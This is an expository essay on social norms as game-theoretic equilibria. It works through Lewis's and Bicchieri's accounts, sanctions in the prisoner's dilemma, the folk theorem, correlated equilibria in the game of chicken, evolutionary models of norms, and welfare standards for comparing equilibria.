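# Social Norms as Equilibria: What Makes One Norm Better Than Another for a Group

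## What it means for a norm to be an equilibrium

Social norms are the informal rules of a group, such as queuing in order, returning favours or keeping quiet late at night. People follow them although no law requires it, and tend to think badly of those who don't. Since the 1960s many philosophers and economists have explained norms with game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. On their account a norm lasts because it is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that each member of the group has reason to keep up as long as the others do.

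The idea that norms are equilibria is older than game theory. David Hume described two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything, and he explained property and money in much the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. Game theory adds a numerical test of whether a pattern will hold. But most groups could hold to many different patterns, some of them much worse to live under than others.

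### Games and the side of the road

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in any situation the game may produce. In the simplest games, it is a single choice. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, for whatever reason, so it need not be money.

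Suppose two drivers approach each other on a country road, and each keeps either to the left or to the right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they crash and each gets 0. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the driver who picks the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Both drivers keeping right is an equilibrium because a driver who alone moves to the left reduces their payoff from 1 to 0. Both keeping left is another, for the same reason. In a third, worse equilibrium, each driver picks a side by tossing a fair coin. They crash half the time, but neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, since either side gives an expected payoff of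 ½ when the other driver is tossing a coin.

The driving game is a coordination game: it has at least two equilibria, and the players share an interest in reaching one of them, though they may disagree about which. *Norms as Equilibria* (Lahno 2016) uses the standard example of a couple, Adam and Berta, who want to spend the evening together but cannot get in touch beforehand. Adam would rather meet at the wrestling (2 for him, 1 for her) and Berta at the cinema (1 for him, 2 for her), and an evening apart is worth 0 to both. A rule that couples do what the man prefers solves their problem. Once each expects the other to follow it, neither gains by going elsewhere, even though Berta knows that she gets less than Adam every time.

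### Lewis on convention

David Lewis developed the first detailed theory of this kind in his book *Convention* (1969). He was trying to solve a puzzle about language. If words get their meanings by convention, and conventions are agreements, what language did the first speakers use to agree? Lewis answered that a convention requires a recurring coordination problem and the right expectations, but no agreement, explicit or tacit.

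He considered a population whose members repeatedly face the same kind of situation, and a regularity R in how they behave in it. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, R is a convention if and only if five conditions hold and it is common knowledge that they do. With keeping right as R, the conditions are as follows.

1. Everyone conforms to R. All drivers keep right.
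2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver coming round a bend counts on the oncoming car being on its own side.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about all possible combinations of actions. No driver is hoping for a crash.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, on condition that at least all but one do. If every driver except one keeps right, they all want the last one to keep right as well, and so does the last one.
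5. Everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some other regularity R′, incompatible with R, on condition that at least all but one conform to R′. Keeping left is such an R′.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later loosened "everyone" to "almost everyone", so a rule of the road still counts as a convention when a few drunk or absent-minded drivers break it.

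The fourth and fifth clauses of Lewis's definition are the most important. The fifth makes conventions arbitrary by requiring that there was another way to solve the problem. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that the members of a group need not know of the alternative, since an isolated people might believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language and still speak it by convention. The fourth clause requires more than a Nash equilibrium, in which I have no reason to change what I do. In a Lewis convention, I also want you not to change what you do.

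That extra requirement excludes many stable patterns. In a story that goes back to Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hunt it, while each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 2 and a hare is worth 1. Everyone hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. But Seumas Miller points out that it fails Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter gets 1 whatever the others do and so has no reason to care whether they hunt hare too. Robert Sugden made a similar point about property. When the harm from fighting over something exceeds its value, "whoever already holds it keeps it" can be a stable rule, yet a person who follows that rule would be even happier if other people always gave way.

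Clause 3 rules out serious conflicts of interest. It therefore fits road traffic but not sharing, promise-keeping or paying one's way, where people are tempted to leave the burden to others.

### Bicchieri on social norms

In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) treats a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided that enough others follow it and think it ought to be followed. Such a norm applies in what she calls mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating.

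Her full definition requires that a sufficiently large part of the population know that the rule exists and applies to the situation at hand. These people must also have a conditional preference for conforming, which depends on two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough other people conform. A normative expectation is the belief that enough other people think one ought to conform. These beliefs are enough for some people, but others conform only if they also believe that the people who expect it of them might punish a breach or reward compliance.

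The conditional preference distinguishes a norm from a habit. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but they would keep their coats on even if their neighbours took theirs off. By contrast, an employee who believes that pay should depend on education will not ask for a salary based on education in an office where everyone else goes by seniority. Bicchieri considers many moral rules to be like habits in this respect. Most people would refuse to kill someone they dislike even if they lived among murderers, because their preference does not depend on what others do.

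A norm in this sense can exist without anyone following it. It exists if enough people have the conditional preference, but they follow it only if they also believe that the conditions are met. Bicchieri illustrates this with Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a people close to starvation. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and acquire a claim on them, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing the catch. The norm of reciprocity explained this behaviour even though nobody was reciprocating.

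Bicchieri holds that a norm is an equilibrium when people follow it. For example, if everyone expects reciprocity, everyone reciprocates, which makes the expectation correct. She adds that there can be a second equilibrium in which nobody expects reciprocity or offers it, and everyone's expectations are again correct.

### How a norm changes the game

The prisoner's dilemma shows why conflict of interest needs separate treatment. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Lahno's version, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0.

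| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player in the prisoner's dilemma always does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Because there is only one equilibrium, players can't use a norm to select among several, and a cooperative norm can be an equilibrium only in a different game.

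Sanctions are penalties for breaking a norm, such as a fine or a lost friendship, and they can produce that other game. Suppose the group's norm is "do not defect on someone who cooperates", and anyone who breaks it loses 3.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 5 − 3 = 2 and cooperating yields 3, so mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium. Any sanction above 2 would have the same effect. Against a defector, defecting still yields 1 and cooperating 0, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The norm has turned a dilemma into a coordination game, in which a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. If a player believes the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields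 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is the better choice only when p is above one half.

Sanctioning every defector would remove the bad equilibrium. Mutual defection would then give each player 1 − 3 = −2, and cooperating would be the better choice whatever others do. But it is hard to see who would impose such a sanction in a group where everyone defects.

Bicchieri derives a game of the same form from preferences. A person whose expectations have been met ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting on a cooperator, and being the lone cooperator last. (With the payoffs above, a sanction between 4 and 5 gives the same ranking.) She allows for several motives. Some people fear punishment, some want to please, and others accept that what is expected of them is reasonable and would comply with nobody watching. She also insists that the game changes only for those who follow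 the norm, while everyone else is still playing the prisoner's dilemma. A norm-follower who meets a stranger therefore has to estimate whether the stranger follows the norm too, and may go back to defecting after encountering too many defections.

### Repeated play and the folk theorem

People who deal with each other repeatedly don't need a separate sanction, because each can answer defection with defection. Lahno models this as a series of prisoner's dilemmas that continues after each round with a fixed probability ρ. One strategy, TRIGGER, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round.

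Two TRIGGER players each earn 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − ρ). A player who defects in the first round earns 5 in that round and at most 1 in each later round, for an expected total of at most 5 + ρ/(1 − ρ). Cooperating does at least as well as defecting whenever ρ is one half or more. So two players with an even chance of meeting again can sustain full cooperation solely because of how each would respond if the other defected.

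Unfortunately, the same reasoning also supports other patterns. Both players defecting in every round is an equilibrium at any value of ρ. An equilibrium can also be lopsided, with one player regularly exploiting the other. Suppose Adam and Berta both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Adam defects while Berta cooperates, and any departure from this schedule leads both to defect permanently. Over a long game, Adam averages about 4 a round and Berta about 1.5. But Berta would get only 1 a round if both defected permanently, and if the chance of a further round is about 0.85 or higher, she never gains by departing from the schedule.

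The general result is the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published a proof. If the same players meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, almost any division of gains can be an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on them. In the dilemma above, that worst payoff is 1, since a player can always defect. Early versions assumed players who gave the distant future the same weight as the present. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to players who prefer rewards sooner, provided they are patient enough. Its equilibria are also "perfect", meaning the players would have reason to carry out their threats if someone deviated. With more than two players, the result also requires, roughly, that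 the group can reward or punish one member without doing the same to another.

The theorem is a limited guide to real groups because it assumes that players can see what others did and does not determine which of the many equilibria a group will end up in. It also does not show which norms are good. Fair cooperation, scheduled exploitation and permanent mistrust can all be equilibria of the same repeated game, with the same players and payoffs. A norm that is an equilibrium can therefore last, whether or not it is good for the group. Lahno accordingly treats equilibrium as only a necessary condition for a norm to be effective, and observes that norms need not be fair or efficient.

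Bicchieri remarks that many actual norms are not socially beneficial and are hard to remove once established. She describes how women in a community might all wear a veil that most of them dislike. Each woman believes that the others wear it out of real religious conviction and expect her to do the same, so she wears it too, and the others draw the same conclusion about her. The threat of punishment can also keep a harmful rule in place as firmly as a useful one.

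### The objection that norms are attitudes

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue that norms are shared attitudes, and that the account above describes something else. On their definition, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know this. Normative attitudes include judging that an act is wrong, expecting others to refrain from it, and tending to resent those who don't. The definition does not require any particular behaviour.

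In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) imagine friends who have lunch together every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn. The lunch is a convention, since each friend comes because the others do and another place or time would have worked as well. But no norm requires them to come. They loathe social obligation and would stop enjoying the lunch if anyone felt required to turn up. In a second invented case, Moldovans all accept that one must not urinate in public swimming pools. They disapprove of anyone who does it, feel embarrassed when they do it themselves, and know that their compatriots feel the same. Yet urinating in the pool is widespread. Southwood and Eriksson conclude that the norm exists even though people don't generally follow it.

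The lunch example is a problem for Lewis, who held that a convention is by its nature a socially enforced norm, because people reproach those who break it. It leaves the equilibrium account of norms largely intact, since that account never implied that every equilibrium is a norm. The swimming pool example is harder for the account to handle. It counts directly against the economist H. Peyton Young, who had defined a norm as equilibrium behaviour in a game that many members of a society play repeatedly. It has less force against Bicchieri, who holds that a norm can exist without people following it. She also expects many people to break a norm when they comply only under threat of sanction and a breach is invisible, as it easily can be in a swimming pool.

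*Explaining Norms* gives further counterexamples to Bicchieri's definition of a norm, which Galoob and Hill (2015) summarise in *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance*. The "Chastians" live chastely, but each would like to live by an unchaste norm if the others did. *Explaining Norms* argues that, by Bicchieri's definition, they already have an unchaste norm, which seems absurd. The "Philanthropians" have a norm of giving away income and disapprove of those who keep theirs, although almost all of them would rather spend the money on luxuries.

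Gaus's review of the book, also titled *Explaining Norms* (2014), argues that such cases test a definition against the way English speakers use the word "norm", while a model of behaviour serves a different purpose. If Bicchieri's model yields surprising predictions that experiments confirm, it is a good model even if it misdescribes a society where everyone secretly breaks the norm. Gaus also notes that the book itself, in explaining why norms persist, tries to show that compliance is an equilibrium strategy for rational agents.

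A further reply, which seems stronger when we compare norms by their results, is that a group's payoffs depend on what its members do. A rule that all Moldovans accept and none obeys leaves the water as dirty as no rule at all. Even if we use the word "norm" for the shared attitude, we still need to know whether the behaviour it calls for is an equilibrium, because that decides whether anyone benefits. The same is true of a newer rival account. *What Are Social Norms?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2025) grounds norms in acts of communication, as when a neighbour says at a meeting that people here keep the noise down after ten and everyone nods. That exchange doesn't settle whether the street is quiet at eleven.

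The equilibrium account needs some of its critics' ideas to explain why people punish breaches and why anyone follows a norm first. The sanction of 3 in the dilemma above was simply assumed. In life, sanctions mostly come from people who resent the breach and say so, and Verbeek (2010), in *Conventions, Norms and Law*, accordingly analyses social norms as conventions backed by resentment, indignation and similar dispositions. Lahno argues that if everyone has reason to follow a norm only when others will, and everyone knows this, then nobody has a reason to go first. Someone must be ready to follow the rule because it is the rule, a motive that has no place in the standard theory of rational choice. Southwood and Eriksson would add that norms chiefly serve to make people answerable to one another, whereas conventions serve coordination. A group might value that answerability for its own sake,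 and a score based only on outcomes would leave it out unless the payoffs already included it.

### From lasting norms to better ones

Here, a norm is a rule backed by expectations and perhaps sanctions, and an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which a group may settle while the rule is in place. In the sanctioned dilemma, players can have a sensible norm and a sufficient penalty and still be stuck in the equilibrium of mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. How much such a norm helps a group therefore depends on both how good the cooperative equilibrium is and how likely the group is to reach it. Young's *Social norms* describes the function of norms as coordinating expectations in interactions with several equilibria, and reports that evolutionary models predict that some norms are more stable than others in the long run. So the equilibria that the folk theorem allows need not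 be equally likely.

The claim to be tested is that one norm is better than another for a group when it leads the group more reliably to a better equilibrium. Both "better equilibrium" and "more reliably" still need more exact definitions. Adam would call the timetable that gives him 4 and Berta 1.5 better than plain cooperation, which gives them 3 each, but Berta would not. A rule that works reliably among people who already trust each other may fail among people who don't.

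## Norms as rules for responding to shared signals

The timetable under which Adam exploited Berta required them to act differently in odd and even rounds, although the payoffs were the same in both. Many everyday norms also make an action depend on a feature of the situation that would not matter otherwise. Drivers stop when a light is red, and shop assistants serve whoever reached the counter first. Such a norm is a rule for responding to a signal, so analyzing it requires a wider notion of equilibrium than Nash's.

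The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 and developed the idea in 1987. In a correlated equilibrium, players condition their actions on signals, and no player can gain by responding differently to their own signal. For example, a referee could draw a combination of actions at random, using odds that everyone knows, and tell each player only their own part. If each player does best by obeying as long as the others obey, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because the definition allows signals that give a player no information about anyone else's. Other correlated equilibria are possible when a player's instruction is evidence about the instructions given to others.

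Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, argues that most social norms work like this referee, which he calls a choreographer. He imagines a town with a grid of streets. "Whoever reaches the crossing first goes first" works in light traffic, but in heavier traffic cars spend much of their time stopping. Giving north–south drivers permanent priority may leave east–west drivers stuck. Alternating lights avoid both problems, and the town can lengthen the green phase for the busier direction. "Go on green" is an equilibrium strategy in a larger game in which the lights move first. It isn't a strategy in the original game, which has no lights.

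Property works in a similar way. In a second example from Gintis, two parties contest a territory worth v, and each can fight or back down. If both fight, they risk an injury that means a loss of w, which is greater than v. If both back down, each gets v/2 on average. If they cannot tell their roles apart, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to fight with probability v/w, for an average payoff of v/2 × (1 − v/w) each. With v = 10 and w = 12, that is about 0.83.

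Now suppose both know who arrived first, and the norm is that the first arrival fights and the second backs down. If each is first half the time, each averages 5. Someone who always fought would average 4.5 against people who follow the norm, and someone who always backed down would average 2.5, so nobody has a reason to ignore the norm.

### Rules in equilibrium

Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, use the same idea to settle a dispute about what institutions are. Formal rules don't always govern behavior, which is a problem for the school that identifies institutions with rules. In 2010, France still had a 1799 law against women wearing trousers, long after anyone had tried to apply it. On many American highways with a 65 mph limit, the effective limit is nearer 75 because the police tolerate speeds up to about that and drivers know it.

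The rival school identifies institutions with equilibria, which includes too much. Mutual defection in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium, but it requires no coordination. Hindriks and Guala conclude that an institution is a set of rules in equilibrium, in which people make their actions depend on a common signal. In the later *The nature and significance of social ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2023) write these rules as "If D, do A", where D is the signal and A the action. People need the rule as well as the signal because a red lamp has no meaning until they have a rule for responding to it.

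### A coin toss in the game of chicken

The game of chicken shows how much a signal can be worth to a group. Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each either yields or goes.

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to go if the other yields and to yield if the other goes. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes and the other yields, and a third in which both randomise. If the other driver yields with probability q, yielding earns 6q + 2(1 − q) on average and going earns 7q. These are equal when q is 2/3, so when both yield two-thirds of the time, neither can gain by changing. Each then gets 14/3, or about 4.67, on average, and they crash one time in nine.

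Suppose the group adopts a norm to prevent the crashes, under which a coin toss that both drivers can see determines who yields. Both have reason to obey, since the driver who is supposed to yield would crash by going, and the other would get less by yielding. They never crash if they follow the norm, but each gets 7 half the time and 2 half the time. That average of 4.5 is less than they would get from random play without the norm.

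The coin eliminates crashes, but it also eliminates the cases in which both drivers yield. Under random play, both yield four times in nine, and the pair then gets 12, compared with 9 when one yields and the other goes. The territory game has no such loss, because two parties who back down share the same v that one of them would otherwise take whole.

### Private signals and the obedience condition

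A better norm would have both drivers yield some of the time. They cannot agree to yield every time, because each would then gain by going. But they can both yield sometimes if neither knows for certain what the other has been told.

Suppose a referee draws "both yield" with probability 1/2, and each of the two combinations in which one driver goes and the other yields with probability 1/4. The referee tells each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so going earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. A driver told to yield knows that the other will also yield with probability 2/3, because each driver is told to yield with probability 3/4 and both are told to yield with probability 1/2. Obeying then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and going earns 7 × 2/3, which is also 14/3. So neither driver gains by disobeying, and each averages 5.25.

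To see why the referee can go no further, call the weight on mutual yielding w and split the rest equally between the other two combinations. A driver told to yield then expects the other to yield with probability 2w/(1 + w). Obeying is at least as good as going when

6 × 2w + 2 × (1 − w) ≥ 7 × 2w,

which simplifies to w ≤ 1/2. Above that, a driver told to yield is so confident that the other is yielding too that going becomes the better bet. Each driver's average payoff is 4.5 + 1.5w, so the norm does better than random play once w exceeds 1/9 and is at its best at 1/2. Occasionally telling both drivers to go would not loosen the limit, because it does nothing to make a driver who is told to yield more cautious.

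At w = 1/2, a driver told to yield is indifferent between yielding and going, so the driver has only a weak reason to obey. If the referee chose w = 0.45 instead, both drivers would have a definite reason to obey, and each driver's payoff would fall by less than 0.08.

Real traffic lights have a similar limit. They include a short phase when both roads have a red light, so that cars already in the crossing can clear it. Lahno works out when a driver who sees red but can't see the other light has reason to stop. In his version, stopping is worth 1, going while the other driver stops is worth 2, and a crash is worth 0. Stopping is the better choice unless the all-red phase takes up more time than the other road's green.

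### Norms as pairs of beliefs

So far the referee has chosen the signals and told the players what to do. Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, ask how such a pattern could develop without a referee. In their model, people observe events that have no inherent meaning and no effect on payoffs, and may form beliefs about them that resemble superstitions. A norm consists of a prescription, which assigns the holder an action for each event, and a description of how the holder expects others to act. Only the prescription affects the holder's payoff in a given encounter, but whether following it makes sense depends on the description.

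They sort norms into classes by how well the two parts fit together, and the game of chicken supplies an example of each.

- A null norm prescribes something that is not the best response to its own description. "I always yield, and others always yield" is null, because a person who believed it would do better to go.
- A rational norm prescribes a best response to its description. "I always go, and others always yield" is rational in this sense, however unpleasant.
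- An empirically validatable norm is a rational norm whose prescription is also a best response to what the holders of some rational norm actually do. The norm of always going qualifies if its holders meet people who always yield because they expect others to go.
- A consistent norm passes that test when its holders meet each other. Always going fails it, because two holders crash. "I follow my signal, and others follow theirs" passes, provided that the odds satisfy the obedience condition.

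The next class consists of evolutionarily stable norms, which a small number of people with a different norm cannot displace. Morsky and Akçay prove that every such norm is consistent. When nearly everyone holds a norm, its holders mostly meet one another and so face the behaviour it prescribes. If following the norm is not the best response to others who follow it, a newcomer whose norm prescribes a better response earns more, and others imitate them. Some consistent norms are not stable, however, and the best-response norms are a smaller set within the stable ones.

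Morsky and Akçay also apply the model to chicken and to a bargaining game, and find that the correlation between events can ease a social dilemma or worsen it. How well a group does therefore depends partly on which events its members happen to notice.

### How temptation limits a signal

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restates this theory for Markov games, in which the world moves through a series of states and each player acts on a partial view of the current state. Researchers use these games to study programs that learn from rewards alongside each other. Puelma Touzel analyses a simple version in which the players' actions don't change the state and the state doesn't affect their rewards, so the state serves only as a source of signals.

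This simplification lets Puelma Touzel map where following the signal is rational across the whole family of chicken games. The two variables are the weight on mutual yielding and the temptation, which is how much more a driver gets by going than by yielding when the other yields. The table converts the results to the payoffs used above. Only the payoff for going when the other driver yields changes from row to row.

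| Reward for going when the other yields | Largest weight on mutual yielding | Random play | Public coin | Best private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/2 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 5.25 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 3.60 | 5.50 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 3.33 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

As temptation grows, the referee must recommend mutual yielding less often, but the payoff from the best private signals still rises relative to random play, from about 1.1 times as much in the table's first row to 1.8 times in the last. The coin failed only narrowly, since it does worse than random play only when the reward for going is below about 7.12. A small difference in payoffs can therefore determine whether a simple norm of taking turns helps or harms, and members of a real group might struggle to estimate that difference.

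Puelma Touzel then lets norms compete, so that those earning more than the population average spread and the rest shrink. When the weight on mutual yielding was 1/2, almost every starting mixture led to the signal-following norm. Random play was technically stable, but shifting one-thousandth of the population was enough to dislodge it. At a weight of 1/5, a sizeable share of starting mixtures led instead to the opposite norm, in which people go when told to yield and yield when told to go. With the original payoffs, a group that settled on this opposite norm would crash one time in five and earn 3.6 each, well below the 4.67 from random play.

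These simulations probably make the opposite norm look too robust. Puelma Touzel excludes norms of always yielding because they are supposedly never rational, but yielding is the best response to someone who always goes. In the analysis, the opposite norm becomes stable once the weight falls to about 1/3. If people who always yield could enter, they would do better than followers of the opposite norm at any weight above 1/5.

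### Where the shared signal comes from

Lahno objects that the theory assumes the expectations it needs. Gintis relies on a theorem of Aumann's, which shows that a literal referee is unnecessary. If all the players maximise their expected payoff and start from a common prior, meaning the same initial estimate of how likely each state of the world is, their behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium. This leaves open where the common prior comes from. Gintis answers that a society's culture supplies it, and accepts that the analysis fails for people who disagree fundamentally about how their society works. Lahno replies that the theory then relies on shared expectations without explaining them. To learn why one norm develops and another does not, we have to turn to sociology or psychology.

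This objection is sound, but it is stronger for some signals than for others. Public signals are easy to find. Guala and Hindriks describe a river that served as a border because people could not cross it. It can still serve as one after it dries up, even though nobody gave it that function. Past behaviour can also be the signal. In an appendix, Puelma Touzel describes agents who treat a pair's actions from the previous round as their instructions. In a large population, the norm of following these instructions reproduces the signals it depends on, which explains how a pattern continues but not how it starts.

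The private signals that raised the payoff from 4.5 to 5.25 are harder to obtain. They must be drawn with particular probabilities, and neither player can be allowed to see the other's instruction. A traffic engineer can arrange that, but signals such as order of arrival and possession are usually visible to both sides. Customs that develop without a designer may therefore be limited to the kind of coordination the coin provides.

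The theory also may not cover all institutions. Rabinowicz (2018), in *Are Institutions Rules in Equilibrium?*, finds no justification for Guala's claim that institutional equilibria necessarily involve correlation devices. He adds that the rules of some institutions are not in equilibrium and are not meant to be. Keeping to the right on an empty road seems to need no signal. Hindriks and Guala would count past driving as a signal, but if any precedent counts, the claim that every institution needs a signal has very little content.

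### Why people feel bound

The other objection is that people often experience a norm as an obligation and follow it even when breaking it would benefit them more. In the examples so far, each person does best by following the signal. Gintis expects the norm and self-interest to conflict when the choreographer lacks information that individuals have. His example is a town where police officers must file a report on every criminal they catch. The town pays a fixed reward for each accurate report, but an officer loses more by filing one when the offender offers a bribe or belongs to the officer's own ethnic group. A purely selfish officer will let such offenders go. If officers have absorbed a police culture of honesty, and being honest is worth some amount α to them, they file whenever the loss is below the reward plus α.

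He calls this a normative predisposition and suggests that humans evolved it through genes and culture together. Lahno points out that it conflicts with the standard assumption that people act only for the consequences. He also notes that Gintis uses it to explain why people obey when doing so leaves them worse off, but not why they choose one equilibrium over another, where it would be just as useful. Guala and Hindriks in effect accept that signals are not enough. For conflicts of interest, such as whether a farmer returns a neighbour's help with the harvest, they describe a separate theory in which people believe they ought to follow the rule and have conditional preferences of the kind Bicchieri describes.

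The theory of signals therefore doesn't explain the sense of obligation, but it can show how much a group gains from it. Suppose that both drivers in the original game of chicken will obey an instruction as long as disobeying would gain them no more than α. The obedience condition then becomes w ≤ (2 + α)/(4 − α), for α up to 1. With α at 0.4, the referee can recommend mutual yielding two-thirds of the time, and each driver's average payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.5. With α at 1, the drivers no longer need a signal, and they can yield to each other every time and get 6 each.

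## Which outcomes count as better, and compared with what

The norms for the game of chicken were easy to compare because both drivers did equally well under each. Norms are harder to compare when one member of the group does better and another does worse, as with the timetable that let Adam exploit Berta. We then need a standard for weighing one person's payoff against another's. We also need to know which other norms the group could have had.

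### Four standards and three equilibria

Suppose two people's dealings have three possible equilibria, A, B and C, and a different norm leads to each. The two people's payoffs are (5, 5) in A, (9, 3) in B and (4, 4) in C.

The least controversial standard comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Moving from C to A is a Pareto improvement, because both people gain 1. But this standard can't rank B against A or C, since any move to or from B leaves someone worse off. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. A would be payoff-dominant if A and C were the only equilibria, but with B included, there is no payoff-dominant equilibrium.

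To rank all three, we need a welfare function, a rule that turns all members' payoffs into one score. Utilitarians add the payoffs together. People who care most about the worst-off member can use the lowest payoff as the score. The Nash bargaining product multiplies the members' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree.

| | A (5, 5) | B (9, 3) | C (4, 4) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
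| Sum | 10 | 12 | 8 | B |
| Lowest payoff | 5 | 3 | 4 | A |
| Nash product, measured from (0, 0) | 25 | 27 | 16 | B |
| Nash product, measured from (2, 2) | 9 | 7 | 4 | A |

A beats C in every row, but the standards disagree about B, which has the highest sum and the lowest minimum.

The Nash product's ranking of A and B changes with the fallback payoffs because the product depends on the proportional change in each player's gain. Measured from (0, 0), a move from A to B raises the first player's gain by 80% and cuts the second player's by 40%, so the product rises slightly (1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08). If both can fall back on 2, the same move raises the first player's gain from 3 to 7 but cuts the second player's from 3 to 1, so the product falls from 9 to 7. A and B tie when both can fall back on 1.

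Bargaining power therefore affects the Nash product. If only the first player can get 2 without an agreement, the product is 15 for A and 21 for B. If only the second player can, it is 15 for A and 9 for B. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, treats the highest Nash product as a prediction of what two rational people would agree on face to face, using whatever power each has. It is more doubtful as a standard of what is good for a group, since it gives less to people who would do badly without an agreement.

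The Nash product has one technical advantage over the sum and the lowest payoff. A payoff represents how strongly one player wants an outcome, and the game does not fix the size of the unit. If we triple all the second player's payoffs, the equilibria stay the same, but their payoffs become (5, 15), (9, 9) and (4, 12). The sum now favours A and the lowest payoff favours B, which reverses both results. Every Nash product triples, so the ranking by Nash product does not change. Anyone who uses the sum or the lowest payoff must first decide how much a unit of one person's payoff is worth in units of another's.

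*Entropy-Norm space for geometric selection of strict Nash equilibria in n-person games* (Leoneti and Prataviera, 2020) proposes a way to combine total payoff and equality in a single score. The method rates each equilibrium for equality, using the entropy of the players' shares, and for size, using the square root of the sum of squared payoffs. It rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and selects the equilibrium closest to a perfect score on both. In the example above, it selects A. But the rescaling depends on which equilibria are compared. If we remove C, which nobody would choose over A, then A and B tie.

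Leoneti and Prataviera apply their method to five Brazilian students who had to choose a holiday destination together. Their model of the students' preferences gave four equilibria, each a different destination. Destination D had the highest total payoff, the highest minimum payoff and the best combined score. The group nevertheless chose C, because one student already knew D and firmly opposed it. In the model, that student's payoff was 0.396 for D and only 0.103 for C, yet the student was satisfied with the result. The model had probably got this student's payoffs wrong. Any standard for comparing equilibria can give the wrong answer if the payoffs are wrong.

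So far, the group has had to choose A, B or C. If the two players' roles are interchangeable, (3, 9) is also an equilibrium, and the players can take turns getting 9. Each then averages 6, which is more than either gets under A. Neither has a reason to break the pattern if each outcome in it is an equilibrium of a single encounter. Taking turns has the same sum as B and a higher Nash product than any other option, from either starting point. It also has a higher lowest payoff than A, which ranked first among the equilibria on that measure only because the list left out taking turns.

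Taking turns requires people to meet more than once. If they meet only once, they can toss a coin to choose between (9, 3) and (3, 9). Each then has an expected payoff of 6, but one of them will end up with 3. Someone who cares about what people actually get, and not just their expected payoffs, might still prefer A.

### Choosing without knowing your place

One way to choose between these standards is to ask which equilibrium people would pick if they didn't know which player they would be. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing the basic institutions of their society in their own interest, but behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their social position and talents from them. He calls this the original position. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same idea in the 1950s, but he and Rawls disagreed about how a rational person would choose.

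Rawls thought that such a person would follow the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible result. This leads to his difference principle, which judges institutions by how the worst-off person fares and so ranks A above B in the example. Harsanyi thought that a rational person would maximise expected utility, treating each position as equally likely. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that a society's welfare is the arithmetical mean of its members' utilities. The mean is 5 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C, so he would choose B.

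Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that maximin is irrational even in everyday life, since anyone who followed it could never cross a street. Suppose you live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying out the next day. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

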